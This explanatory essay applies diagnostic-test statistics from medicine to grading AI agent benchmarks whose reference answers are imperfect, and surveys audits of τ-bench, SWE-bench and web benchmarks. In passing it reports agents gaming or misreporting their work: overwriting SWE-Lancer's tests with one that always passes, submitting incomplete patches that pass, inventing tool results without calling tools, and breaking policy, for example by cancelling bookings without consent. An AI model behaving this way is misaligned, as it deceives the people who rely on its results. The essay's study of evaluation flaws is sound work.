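# Evaluating AI agents when the reference answers are imperfect

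## How agent runs are graded, and what medicine means by an imperfect reference

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as calling software tools, clicking on a web page or editing code. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A run (or trajectory) is one attempt at a task, together with the full record of what the agent did and observed. Each task has a grader, a procedure that decides whether a run succeeded. The benchmark's success rate is the share of runs that pass.

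Treating that number as a fact about the agent assumes that the grader's verdict on a run equals the verdict of an expert who has gone through the whole record. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption as an equation. The two verdicts often differ. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They evaluate a new blood test by comparing it with the best existing way of detecting the disease, which also makes mistakes. Their statistics apply fairly directly to agents once it is clear which part of a benchmark corresponds to the patient and which to the test.

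### One task, five graders

Suppose an airline customer asks to cancel a booking and get a refund. This task resembles those in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Before cancelling, it must obtain the user's identity, the reservation number and the reason. Business-class passengers may always cancel. Economy passengers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if they have insurance that covers the reason. The agent must also list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. The cancellation tool does not check who qualifies, so the agent has to. If this customer is flying business class, the right result is a cancelled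 booking with a refund to the original card.

The most literal grader compares the run with a gold trajectory, the single sequence of actions that the benchmark's author recorded as correct. Here the sequence might be to look up the customer, look up the reservation, and cancel it. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) uses both an exact match and a looser check that the required tools appear in the right order. Such a grader catches an agent that cancels before looking up the fare class, an error that the final database would not show. It may also reject an agent that opens the reservation before the customer's profile, although the order of those two look-ups makes no difference. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives reordered read-only calls as an example of why a reference path alone cannot settle correctness, and *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes trajectory evaluators for still relying mostly on one path. Because the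 recorded path here includes only tool calls and not the conversation, an agent can match it perfectly without ever asking the customer to confirm the cancellation.

An end-state check ignores how the agent reached the result. In τ-bench, each task's author records the database changes that a correct run should make. A run passes if its final database is identical to the one those changes produce and if the agent's messages contain any required facts as literal strings. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is their product. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that the method's appeal is that many different runs can reach the same target, but that it doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction. It doesn't measure consent either, so an agent that cancels before the user confirms breaks the policy but can still match the target database.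 Yao and colleagues give the example of a return issued without confirmation, and concede that a pass might be necessary but not sufficient for success.

It is not always necessary either. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended the benchmark and kept both checks, and Vaghasiya and colleagues went through some of the resulting runs by hand. In one task the customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights will cost. The agent made all the expected changes and answered $708, the sum of the two remaining bookings at $402 and $306. The grader failed the run because the expected string was "1628", a total that included flights the customer had just asked to cancel. (The audit's authors also offer a benchmark of their own, so they have some interest in finding faults, but anyone can check this one by addition.)

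End-state checks are especially prone to error when an agent does nothing. If a customer does not qualify for a cancellation, the database should end up unchanged. EvalScope's documentation page *tau2 bench* reproduces such a task, in which the list of expected actions is empty and the only criterion is a sentence requiring the agent to refuse. Without that sentence, an agent that did nothing would pass. In another run from the audit, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed even though it handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises τ-bench's database comparison for its "unambiguous success criteria". The criteria are unambiguous in that two people who run the check get the same answer, but both would also have passed the agent that didn't process the two returns.

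Software tests check only chosen properties. In τ²-bench, they are small functions that query the final state, for instance to check whether a phone customer's service is connected. For the cancellation, tests might assert that the reservation now has the status "cancelled" and that the refund equals the fare. Irrelevant differences elsewhere in the database then don't affect the grade, but relevant ones can be missed too. For example, if the agent also cancels a second booking and nobody wrote a test for that, the run passes.

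Tests are the usual grader for coding agents, and would be the natural choice if the task were to write the airline's refund routine. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, explains that SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real bug reports from Python projects, passes a solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. But a test can fail a solution for not meeting a requirement that the task never stated. The guide mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, which found that tests could depend on a file path that the instructions did not give. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building coding tasks, has an agent review every assertion for unsupported restrictions such as exact wording, incidental order or internal structure.

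A language model can also act as judge. It reads the record and answers questions put in ordinary language, so it can catch the missing yes if its instructions ask about it. In Anthropic's illustrative refund task, a judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly, while code checks that the refund went through. The code check is useful because a judge that reads only the conversation can't tell whether the agent called the refund tool or merely announced the refund. Vaghasiya and colleagues list hallucinated completion among the typical failures of model judges. A judge can also give different verdicts when it reads the same run twice. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, add that this kind of evaluation inherits the judge model's biases.

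That leaves the human expert, who can read the conversation, the policy and the database together, notice both the missing yes and the wrong expected total, and decide whether the customer got what they asked for. But expert review is slow. The three annotators in the audit spent 89 hours on 496 runs, or about 11 minutes per run. El Filali and Bedar observe that teams therefore use expert judgment mostly to calibrate faster graders.

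Experts disagree as well. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had specialists label 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. On the runs that two people labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 88.4% agreement for phone-operating agents. Both studies settled disagreements through discussion, which gives each run a single label, but that label may still be wrong.

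The information experts are given also affects what their labels can test. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs without knowing the model judge's verdicts, but with exactly the information the judge had, including the completion criteria. This is a sensible way to measure whether people and the model agree on the same judging task, but it is poor at detecting errors in the criteria, because those would mislead both.

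### The vocabulary of diagnostic tests

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on tasks like the cancellation, and someone knows the truth about every run. The figures are invented.

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 51 | 4 (false passes) | 55 |
| Grader fails | 9 (false fails) | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The *target condition* is the property one wants to know about, in this case real success. Its *prevalence* is the share of cases that have it, here 60%. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the test reports as having it: the grader passes 51 of 60 successful runs, or 85%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that the test reports as lacking it: 36 of 40, or 90%. *Youden's J* puts the two into one number,

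J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75.

J is also the gap between the pass rate of good runs (85%) and that of bad runs (10%). *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) explains that J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that is equally likely to come out positive whether or not the condition is present. A negative J (the minimum is −1) means the test is more likely to come out positive when the condition is absent than when it is present.

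A *false fail* is a successful run that the grader fails, and a *false pass* is a failed run that it passes. The usual terms in papers on agents are "false negative" and "false positive", but these are confusing when the target condition is something bad. For a safety monitor, a "positive" is an unsafe run, so a "false positive" is a safe run flagged as unsafe, which corresponds to a false fail.

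The grader in the table gets 13 verdicts wrong, yet the apparent success rate of 55% is only five points too low, because the false passes offset some of the false fails. If there were nine of each, the apparent rate would be exactly right even though 18 verdicts were wrong. The direction of the error also depends on the agent. The same grader, with the same error rates, would overstate the success rate of a weaker agent. If that agent really succeeded in 20 of 100 runs, the grader would pass 17 of those successes and 8 of the 80 failures, for an apparent rate of 25%.

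Studies of model judges often report *recall*, another name for sensitivity, and *precision*, the share of passes that are real successes. Precision rises with prevalence, so the same grader has a precision of 93% (51 of 55) for the strong agent and 68% (17 of 25) for the weak agent.

The columns of that table give the true status of each case, which nobody knows directly in a real study. Researchers instead use a *reference standard*, the best available method for determining it. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, use *gold standard* only for a reference whose sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. Few references meet this definition; Subtil and colleagues note that even biopsy and autopsy can be wrong. By the same definition, a gold trajectory, a target database, a test suite or an expert's label is only a reference, and its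 quality is unknown until somebody examines it.

### Estimating a success rate and testing a detector

The medical comparison can mean two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

When a benchmark scores an agent, the runs are the patients, success is the condition and the grader is the diagnostic test. The benchmark score estimates prevalence, or how common the condition is, rather than how accurate the test is. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which 100 of 200 people have a disease. The established test detects 80% of the sick and has no false positives, so it gives a prevalence of 40% instead of 50%. A grader that fails one in five successful runs and never passes an unsuccessful one would understate an agent's success rate in the same proportion.

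When researchers test a detector, such as a monitor that flags unsafe runs, the detector takes the place of the new medical test (the *index test*), and somebody else's labels serve as the reference. The results are a sensitivity and a specificity, and mistakes in the labels make the detector look worse, not the agent. Lim and colleagues continue with the same 200 people and a new test that detects 95% of the sick, also without false alarms. Measured against the old test, its sensitivity is correct, at 76 of 80. But the old test had put 20 sick people in the healthy group. The new test detects 19 of them, and each counts as a false alarm, so its measured specificity is 101 of 120, or 84%, when the true figure is 100%. Likewise, a monitor that outperforms the human labellers gets a lower specificity for flagging unsafe runs that they missed.

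Subtil and colleagues derive the general expression. Writing the reference's share of negative results as P(ref −),

measured specificity − true specificity = − prevalence × (1 − reference sensitivity) × J of the index test ÷ P(ref −).

With the figures above, this is −0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about −0.16, which is the drop from 100% to 84%. The corresponding formula for sensitivity shows that false alarms in the reference lower the measured sensitivity. Under these formulas, an imperfect reference can make a useful test look worse but not better. The formulas assume *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth about a case is known, an error by one test doesn't help predict an error by the other. If the monitor and the labellers tend to miss the same unsafe runs, the formulas need another term, which can make the monitor look better than it is.

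Both questions can arise in one study. On prevalence, Lù and colleagues used expert labels to show that the rule-based graders of web benchmarks tend to under-report success. They also used the labels to score model judges as detectors. One judge, built on the small model GPT-4o mini, found 70.8% of the runs that experts had marked for possible side effects, but only 7.2% of its warnings matched an expert's mark. A careless judge would produce such a low figure, and it would be lower still if side effects were rare or the experts overlooked some of them. The reported agreement of 89.3% does not help separate these explanations, because it is about success, not side effects.

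### How medicine came to the problem

Medical researchers have used imperfect references because many diseases had no better standard to compare a test with. Lim and colleagues write that studies of new malaria tests use expert microscopy as the standard, though the accuracy of an individual microscopist is usually unknown. Latent tuberculosis has no gold standard. Cancer can be diagnosed from tissue, but doctors take tissue only from patients they already strongly suspect of having the disease.

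In 1980 Hui and Walter published the first statistical model for estimating the accuracy of two tests without assuming that either is always correct. It uses results from giving both tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Walter and Irwig adapted the model in 1988 to three tests in one population, and in 1995 Joseph and colleagues proposed a Bayesian version, which can use outside knowledge about the tests. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* recounts that the STARD reporting guideline, published in 2003 and revised in 2015, asks authors to say which reference standard they used and how they applied it.

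An imperfect reference can greatly distort a test's measured accuracy. The usual reference for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, is to grow the organism from a patient's blood or other samples. Judged against culture, an antibody test known as ELISA had a specificity of only 73.1%, and researchers discarded it. Lim and colleagues reanalysed data on 320 patients from a hospital in northeast Thailand with models that allow culture to miss cases. They estimated that culture detects only about 62% of infections and that the specificity of ELISA is about 95%. The models assume, among other things, that culture never gives a false positive. Still, across the three combinations of tests that included ELISA, its estimated specificity ranged from 90.6% to 98.3%.

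Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 209 articles that propose or apply methods for this situation, and note that clinicians have made limited use of some of the methods, perhaps because they are complex. For grading agents, the methods fall conveniently into four families. If earlier work has established the reference's error rates, an algebraic correction can remove their effect. If a trustworthy standard exists but costs too much to apply to every case, researchers can verify a sample and extrapolate, but this goes wrong if they ignore how they chose the sample. If several imperfect references are available, a fixed rule or a panel of experts can combine them into one that may be better than any of them alone. If no reference is trustworthy, a latent class model treats the truth as unobserved and infers each test's error rates from how the tests agree and disagree.

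## What counts as a correct run when many paths are valid

A grader's sensitivity and specificity have no meaning until someone defines the target condition, and "the agent did the task" is too vague a definition. Suppose the airline agent cancels the right booking without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires. An end-state check that passes this run is correct if the target condition is a cancelled booking, but it gives a false pass if the condition is a booking cancelled in line with the policy.

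The definition of a correct run can greatly change the success rate. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-bench and finds that 48 of them broke the benchmark's protocol at least once. The success rate among these runs is therefore 100% if only the score counts and 17% if the agent must also follow the protocol, and better grading would not close this gap. The stricter definition isn't necessarily better. The most common violation in the Claude runs, 449 of 723 instances, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbids but which need not affect the customer.

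### Wrong references, incomplete references and ambiguous tasks

A *wrong* reference contradicts the task. In τ²-bench, for example, the expected total of $1,628 included flights the customer had just asked to cancel. Anthropic describes another case, which the evaluation organisation METR found in its own benchmark. Several tasks told the agent to optimize to a stated score, but the grader required a score above it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

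An *incomplete* reference records only one of several valid paths. Every run that matches it is correct, so it produces no false passes, but it fails correct runs that take another path. The number of these false fails depends on how often agents take the recorded path.

An *ambiguous* task has no single correct answer for a reference to match. Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, but this standard can be hard to meet. Anthropic reports that in a τ²-bench flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. If so, the expected end state was incomplete. But an airline might well object to a booking made through a gap in its rules, so the task has no correct verdict unless the benchmark specifies whose interests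 count.

Benchmark developers can correct a wrong reference and add paths to an incomplete one, but they need to rewrite an ambiguous task, because adding paths to it only takes a side in the disagreement. One benchmark can need several of these repairs. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that τ-bench has task definitions that omit legitimate paths, and that it also has reward signals that contradict each other.

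### Six valid orders, one recorded

Suppose a customer wants to cancel three reservations, A, B and C, and qualifies for all three cancellations. The order doesn't matter, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 valid sequences of calls, but the benchmark's reference answer contains only A, B, C. If an agent always completes all three cancellations in a random order, a grader that requires an exact match will pass it one time in six. Its apparent success rate will be about 17%, although its true rate is 100%. The grader's sensitivity for this agent is 1/6, and its specificity is 1 because it passes no bad runs.

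Another agent might always work down the customer's list and score 100%. A third might always start with the last reservation and score 0%. All three agents are equally good at the task.

The number of orders grows quickly, to 24 for four interchangeable calls and 120 for five. Real constraints reduce it (if A had to come before B, three of the six orders would remain), but listing valid paths one at a time soon becomes impractical. *Beyond the Final Answer* calls annotating every valid trajectory "prohibitively expensive" and proposes grading without a reference path. The other option is to describe many paths at once.

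### Partial credit and milestones

The smallest change is to keep the single recorded path and score how closely a run resembles it. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, is a natural measure. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, convert the distance d between sequences of length m and n into a score between 0 and 1:

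score = 1 − 2d ÷ (m + n + d).

They apply this formula to a whole set of acceptable paths. With only the path A, B, C on record, a failed run can score higher than five of the six correct orders. Each of those five is two edits away and scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, while an agent that cancels A and B but forgets C is one edit away and scores 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. The random-order agent averages 0.58, less than an agent that forgets C every time.

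Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Only steps that every good run needs should earn credit.

Steps of this kind are called milestones. The three cancellations would be three unordered milestones, so all six sequences would get full marks. If one step must precede another, the author adds only that constraint. ToolSandbox, a benchmark for tool-using agents, combines milestones with "minefields", events that must not happen.

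*DynSTEER* writes milestones automatically. A language model drafts several plans, normally six, from the instruction, the list of tools and the starting state, without seeing a reference solution. Software discards any plan that names an unavailable tool or has circular ordering. *DynSTEER* keeps a milestone if it appears in a strict majority of the valid plans (at least four out of six). During grading, a run can complete a milestone only after completing everything that must come before it.

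Milestones are supposed to be necessary steps, but a majority vote selects steps that are merely common. If four of the six plans contain an avoidable look-up, it becomes a requirement, and a good run that skips it loses credit. On ToolSandbox, 84.0% of the tool operations in the compiled graphs matched the experts' graphs, so some of the rest may be unnecessary requirements. Recall for forbidden actions, or "minefields", was 75.3%, so the compiled graphs missed about a quarter of those the experts listed. An agent that takes one of these omitted forbidden actions can still pass this part of the check. The customer's spoken consent cannot be a milestone because each milestone must name an available tool, though the model judges that score each stage may detect its absence.

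*DynSTEER* also stops runs early, for instance after 16 observations without progress towards a milestone. An agent on a valid route that isn't in any of the plans could look just like one that is making no progress. The main reported gain is an increase of over 85% in "discriminability", which measures how clearly the scores separate four models. Scores can separate models clearly and still be wrong, so this gain doesn't rule out the problem.

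### An automaton of acceptable paths

CORE describes the acceptable paths with a finite automaton, which consists of a set of states, the actions permitted in each, and the state each action leads to. For the three cancellations, a state is the set of reservations already cancelled, so eight states and twelve transitions cover all six orders. For five cancellations, 32 states replace a list of 120 paths.

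Michelakis and colleagues built 14 simulated worlds with about ten tasks each, and checked the automaton for every task by hand. Their software first removes harmless actions that leave the state unchanged, such as extra look-ups. It then compares the run with every "golden" path (a permitted route without loops) and keeps the best score. An action counts as harmful if the automaton defines no transition for it in the current state.

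This catches things that an end-state check can't. In the Legal Compliance world, agents reached the right final state in 100% of tasks, but their average path score was 0.41. One task was to check whether a certain rule appeared in the terms of service and to enforce it only if it did. An agent enforced the rule without checking. The rule did appear there, so the final state was right. It seems fair to mark this run down, because the same behaviour would have been wrong if the rule had been absent. (A second version of the task, with the rule missing, would let an end-state check expose the same fault.)

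However, the path score is a poor guide to how serious a fault is. Skipping the check in that two-step task scores 0.50, while omitting the command to open the gripper in a six-step robot task scores 0.83, only because the path is longer. Michelakis and colleagues report harmful calls separately, which helps. Their averages also mix different faults. They attribute the low scores in Legal Compliance and Web Browsing to "skipped preconditions or meandering read sequences", but only the skipped preconditions break a requirement. Most of the models were small, so the size of the gap may be different for current agents.

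An agent that takes a valid but unrecorded path is penalized more here than under partial credit. If the author forgets a legitimate action, an agent that uses it loses points and is also recorded as having caused harm. *DetourBench* (2026) identifies a related gap in CORE's efficiency measure. The measure takes the longest golden path that is no longer than the agent's run and divides its length by the run's, so an agent that finds a route shorter than every golden path gets no efficiency score.

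*DetourBench* avoids the problem by using tasks with so few possible states that a program can search all of them and find the minimum number of actions. Unlike a human-written path, which shows only that one route is acceptable, the search proves that no shorter route exists. In 375 runs on 25 tasks, the five models' success rates ranged from 58.7% to 96.0%. On eight of the tasks, every model succeeded in every run, but some took noticeably longer routes than others. The method works only for tasks that a program can search exhaustively, and the paper presents the benchmark as a diagnostic probe, not a representative sample of real work.

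### A reference built from passing runs

Nobody can list every sensible way to repair a bug in a large program, so *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) builds its reference from what agents did. It uses 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each of the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, it merges passing runs into a prefix tree, where runs that start with the same actions share a trunk and branch where their actions diverge. Fixed rules determine which actions count as the same, so two search commands with different names can match. The software never compares a run with a tree that contains it.

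Sahoo and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 100 based on how much of the reference it covered, whether it moved forward through exploring, editing and testing, and how closely its sequence of phases resembled the reference. Passing the tests added ten points. They called a passing run that scored below 47 a "Lucky Pass", and 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) qualified. They then ranked the models by the average score of their passing runs.

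| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
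| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

Ranking the models by quality changes every model's position and moves GPT-4o up five places. The quality ranking was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, so GPT-4o's rise doesn't seem to come from solving only the easy tasks, and the difference in working style may well be real. But the quality ranking isn't a corrected success rate, because it leaves out failures, and GPT-4o fails about two thirds of the time. Nearly half of the Lucky Passes by Opus 4.6 (17 of 35) were short repairs that the model didn't test. If such a patch is right, it still meets the needs of a user who wanted only the patch.

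Merging several runs only partly solves the problem of unrecorded paths. Roughly 53% of passing runs overlapped little with the merged tree, but stayed out of the lowest group because they were coherent and well ordered. These more general measures were not enough to keep 15 other runs from being labeled Lucky Passes, though Sahoo and colleagues classify them as divergent but valid. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and verified the fix, but scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the reference. Excluding the 15 runs lowers the share of Lucky Passes to 9.4%.

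A larger tree would cover more routes but would also be more permissive. Merging the passing runs doesn't make the reference more accurate. The study's combined score ranks a random passing run above a random failing one 76.6% of the time. Comparing each run with the individual passing runs instead raises this to 80.5%. The tree's advantage is that it shows where a run left the known routes.

The opposite problem is a passing run that shouldn't be in any reference. Sahoo and colleagues classify 41 Lucky Passes as incomplete repairs that passed because the tests didn't cover the missing parts. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex worked on a bug in the Python library Requests. It read some files, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and stopped without editing the source code. If the log is complete, this was a false pass, because the bug was still there when the tests passed.

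Such runs can end up in the trees because any passing run is eligible. For 30 of the 47 tasks, the candidates included at least one Lucky Pass. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the trees without Lucky Passes, the Lucky share rose from 8.3% to 9.2% (the rebuilt trees give a different baseline from the main study). The ranking of the models didn't change, which is reassuring. But they used the original scores to decide which runs to remove, so an orderly run with a subtly wrong patch would have stayed in.

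A tree like this would be weakest on rules, because it reflects a rule only to the extent that the agents in the merged runs followed it. If five airline agents all cancelled without asking for confirmation, the reference would not include that step, and an agent that did ask would appear to have taken an extra one.

### Should the path count at all?

An end-state check accepts unforeseen routes to the expected end state, but it rejects any other end state, even a valid one. For example, Anthropic mentions a grader for CORE-Bench (unrelated to CORE) that rejected the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. An end-state check also passes runs that break a rule on the way to the right state. Cao and colleagues estimate that this happened in 27–78% of the reported successes on τ-bench.

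Path requirements are worth keeping because an agent can cause harm that the final state doesn't show. Michelakis and colleagues describe an agent that transfers money by mistake and then reverses the transfer. The final balance is right, but if the network had failed between the two calls, the money would have stayed in the wrong account. They also point out that a moisture sensor that reports only "watered: yes/no" wouldn't record brief over-watering. Some actions can't be reversed, so *DetourBench* records an irreversible wrong decision separately instead of calculating how far the agent was from success. In other tasks, the procedure is part of what the user asked for. *GroundEval* (2026) argues that "the evidence path is part of the answer", and that a true answer is therefore invalid if the agent could not have reached it within the task's limits on access and timing.

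People who have maintained tests that check for particular tool calls in a particular order have argued against them. Anthropic found such checks "too rigid" and the resulting tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. It advises grading what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns developers not to enforce a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks.

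The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's example of a refund task requires the agent to call tools that verify the customer's identity, process a refund below a limit and send a confirmation. Google suggests a softer check, such as a model judge, of whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely, which still involves examining the steps. Both companies reject a fixed sequence that the task doesn't need, and the best examples from CORE involve necessary steps. Benchmark authors can judge a requirement by its source. The airline's policy requires identity checks, but the order A, B, C comes from the habits of whoever wrote the solution. If they can't point to the instruction or foreseeable harm behind a required step, they should probably drop it.

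A requirement that passes this test can be written as a constraint instead of a path. For example, all six orders can satisfy "the customer says yes before each cancellation", and an agent that acts without consent violates it. Checking this constraint requires more than a list of tool calls. Cao and colleagues distinguish a trajectory, which usually records the calls and their parameters, from a procedure, which also includes the policy, what the agent told the customer, and whether these agree.

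Another option is to build the rule into the tools. In *DetourBench*, an agent cannot take the final action until it has looked at the evidence the decision requires. If τ-bench's cancellation tool refused to cancel ineligible bookings, agents could commit fewer violations that an end-state check would miss. But the benchmark would no longer test whether agents follow the policy when nothing forces them to.

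When both path and outcome matter, an evaluation can report the two verdicts side by side or combine them. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), which evaluates agents that move through physical spaces, reports both because its path measure penalizes valid alternative routes and its endpoint measure can't detect erratic detours. Cao and colleagues combine them by disqualifying a successful run if it fails any of six checks on conduct. This suits a company that would never accept a violation, but the checks' errors accumulate. If each check independently flagged 5% of clean runs by mistake, only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of clean successes would pass all six. The grader would fail the rest even if every reference path and end state were perfect.

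## How often references and graders have been found wrong

Researchers who audit agent benchmarks look for false fails, false passes and *broken tasks*. A broken task gives no agent a fair chance, because the instructions, the environment or the expected answer is faulty. When an agent fails such a task, the verdict may be correct, since the task was not done, but it isn't evidence against the agent. Auditors define the term differently, and some call any task with faulty tests broken.

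### Failed runs that deserved better

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures. The agents operated web browsers or desktop software. Two models from different companies read every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause, without seeing the models' answers. In the final labels, 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Of these, 16 were false fails and seven came from broken tasks.

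| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong verdicts but need different fixes. WebArena's matching rules rejected correct answers, such as an accurate list of the single-book recommendations in ten forum posts. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they ran into broken search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts, but in only 24 runs, so its true error rate could still be above 10%.

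The 15.3% figure depends on who labels the runs and what evidence they see. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Without screenshots, one model found eight false fails instead of 14 and the other found six instead of 10, so an audit of text logs alone would probably miss many. Because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, their figures don't show how often these benchmarks pass bad runs.

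A grader can also fail a successful run without checking it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists results on τ-bench's airline tasks for nine models, each run in two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. The Tool-Calling scaffold is specific to this benchmark, while the Generalist scaffold is meant for any kind of task. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower, which seems to be a result of its more general design.

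*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to how conversations end. τ-bench computes a score only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited, so the grader didn't run and HAL recorded a zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

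Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to every run. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed. Not all of this rise comes from real successes that had been marked as failures. Most of it comes from tasks whose reference only reads the database, which an agent passes as long as it changes nothing. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%, but the evidence of real success is much stronger because all 23 newly passing runs had made the required change. HAL's maintainers reproduced the finding and now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound, but the published numbers have not changed.

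### Passes that took no work

τ-bench's leniency towards agents that change nothing sets a surprisingly high minimum score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, applied it to ten benchmarks, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o.

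An agent that reads the policy and explains the refusal deserves to pass these tasks. The false passes come from agents that give up, crash or misread the request. How often that happens differs from agent to agent, so we can't infer that 38% of a real agent's verdicts are false passes.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could still overwrite. An agent could score 100% without solving anything by replacing the tests with one that always passes. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varies the numbers in its inputs but not their shape or memory layout. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of KernelBench programs that an AI system had actually written, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. They also cite Yu and colleagues,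 who found that wrong patches could pass the tests for 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

In WebArena, loose matching and an unchecked model judge inflated scores by 1.4–5.2%. But Dong and colleagues also found a larger share of false fails in WebArena than in the other benchmarks they examined, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

### References that contradict the request

One mistake in a program that generates tasks can make hundreds of references wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tasks, each stored with a gold sequence of tool calls. In 360 of the 945 tasks that could be checked (38%), the stored calls contradicted the request. The generator had often picked random values for the request and then picked new ones for the reference, so a customer might ask about one product while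 the reference specified another. The most common errors were in the product (96 tasks), the number of forecast days (91), the set of tools (58) and the appointment date (57).

Gurram wrote a replacement grader that works out the required calls from the request. Under this grader, agents succeeded in 46.8% of the baseline runs, compared with 27.5% when the stored sequences were the reference, so the stored sequences' errors were mostly false fails. The 38% is a poor guide to other benchmarks because it reflects how one set of generators for simulated tools behaves.

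The same study suggests that human labels can be wrong even when annotators agree. Three annotators labelled 100 runs and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce). But the reference texts they worked from only described the task, for example "Event deleted", and didn't contain the right answer. The annotators' majority disagreed with the new grader on 18 runs. After checking these against the tools' real output, Gurram sided with the grader on 16 and called the other two ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had made up a plausible result. Gurram designed the grader, but the tool outputs come from simulators that mostly give the same answer every time, so anyone with the code can repeat most of the check.

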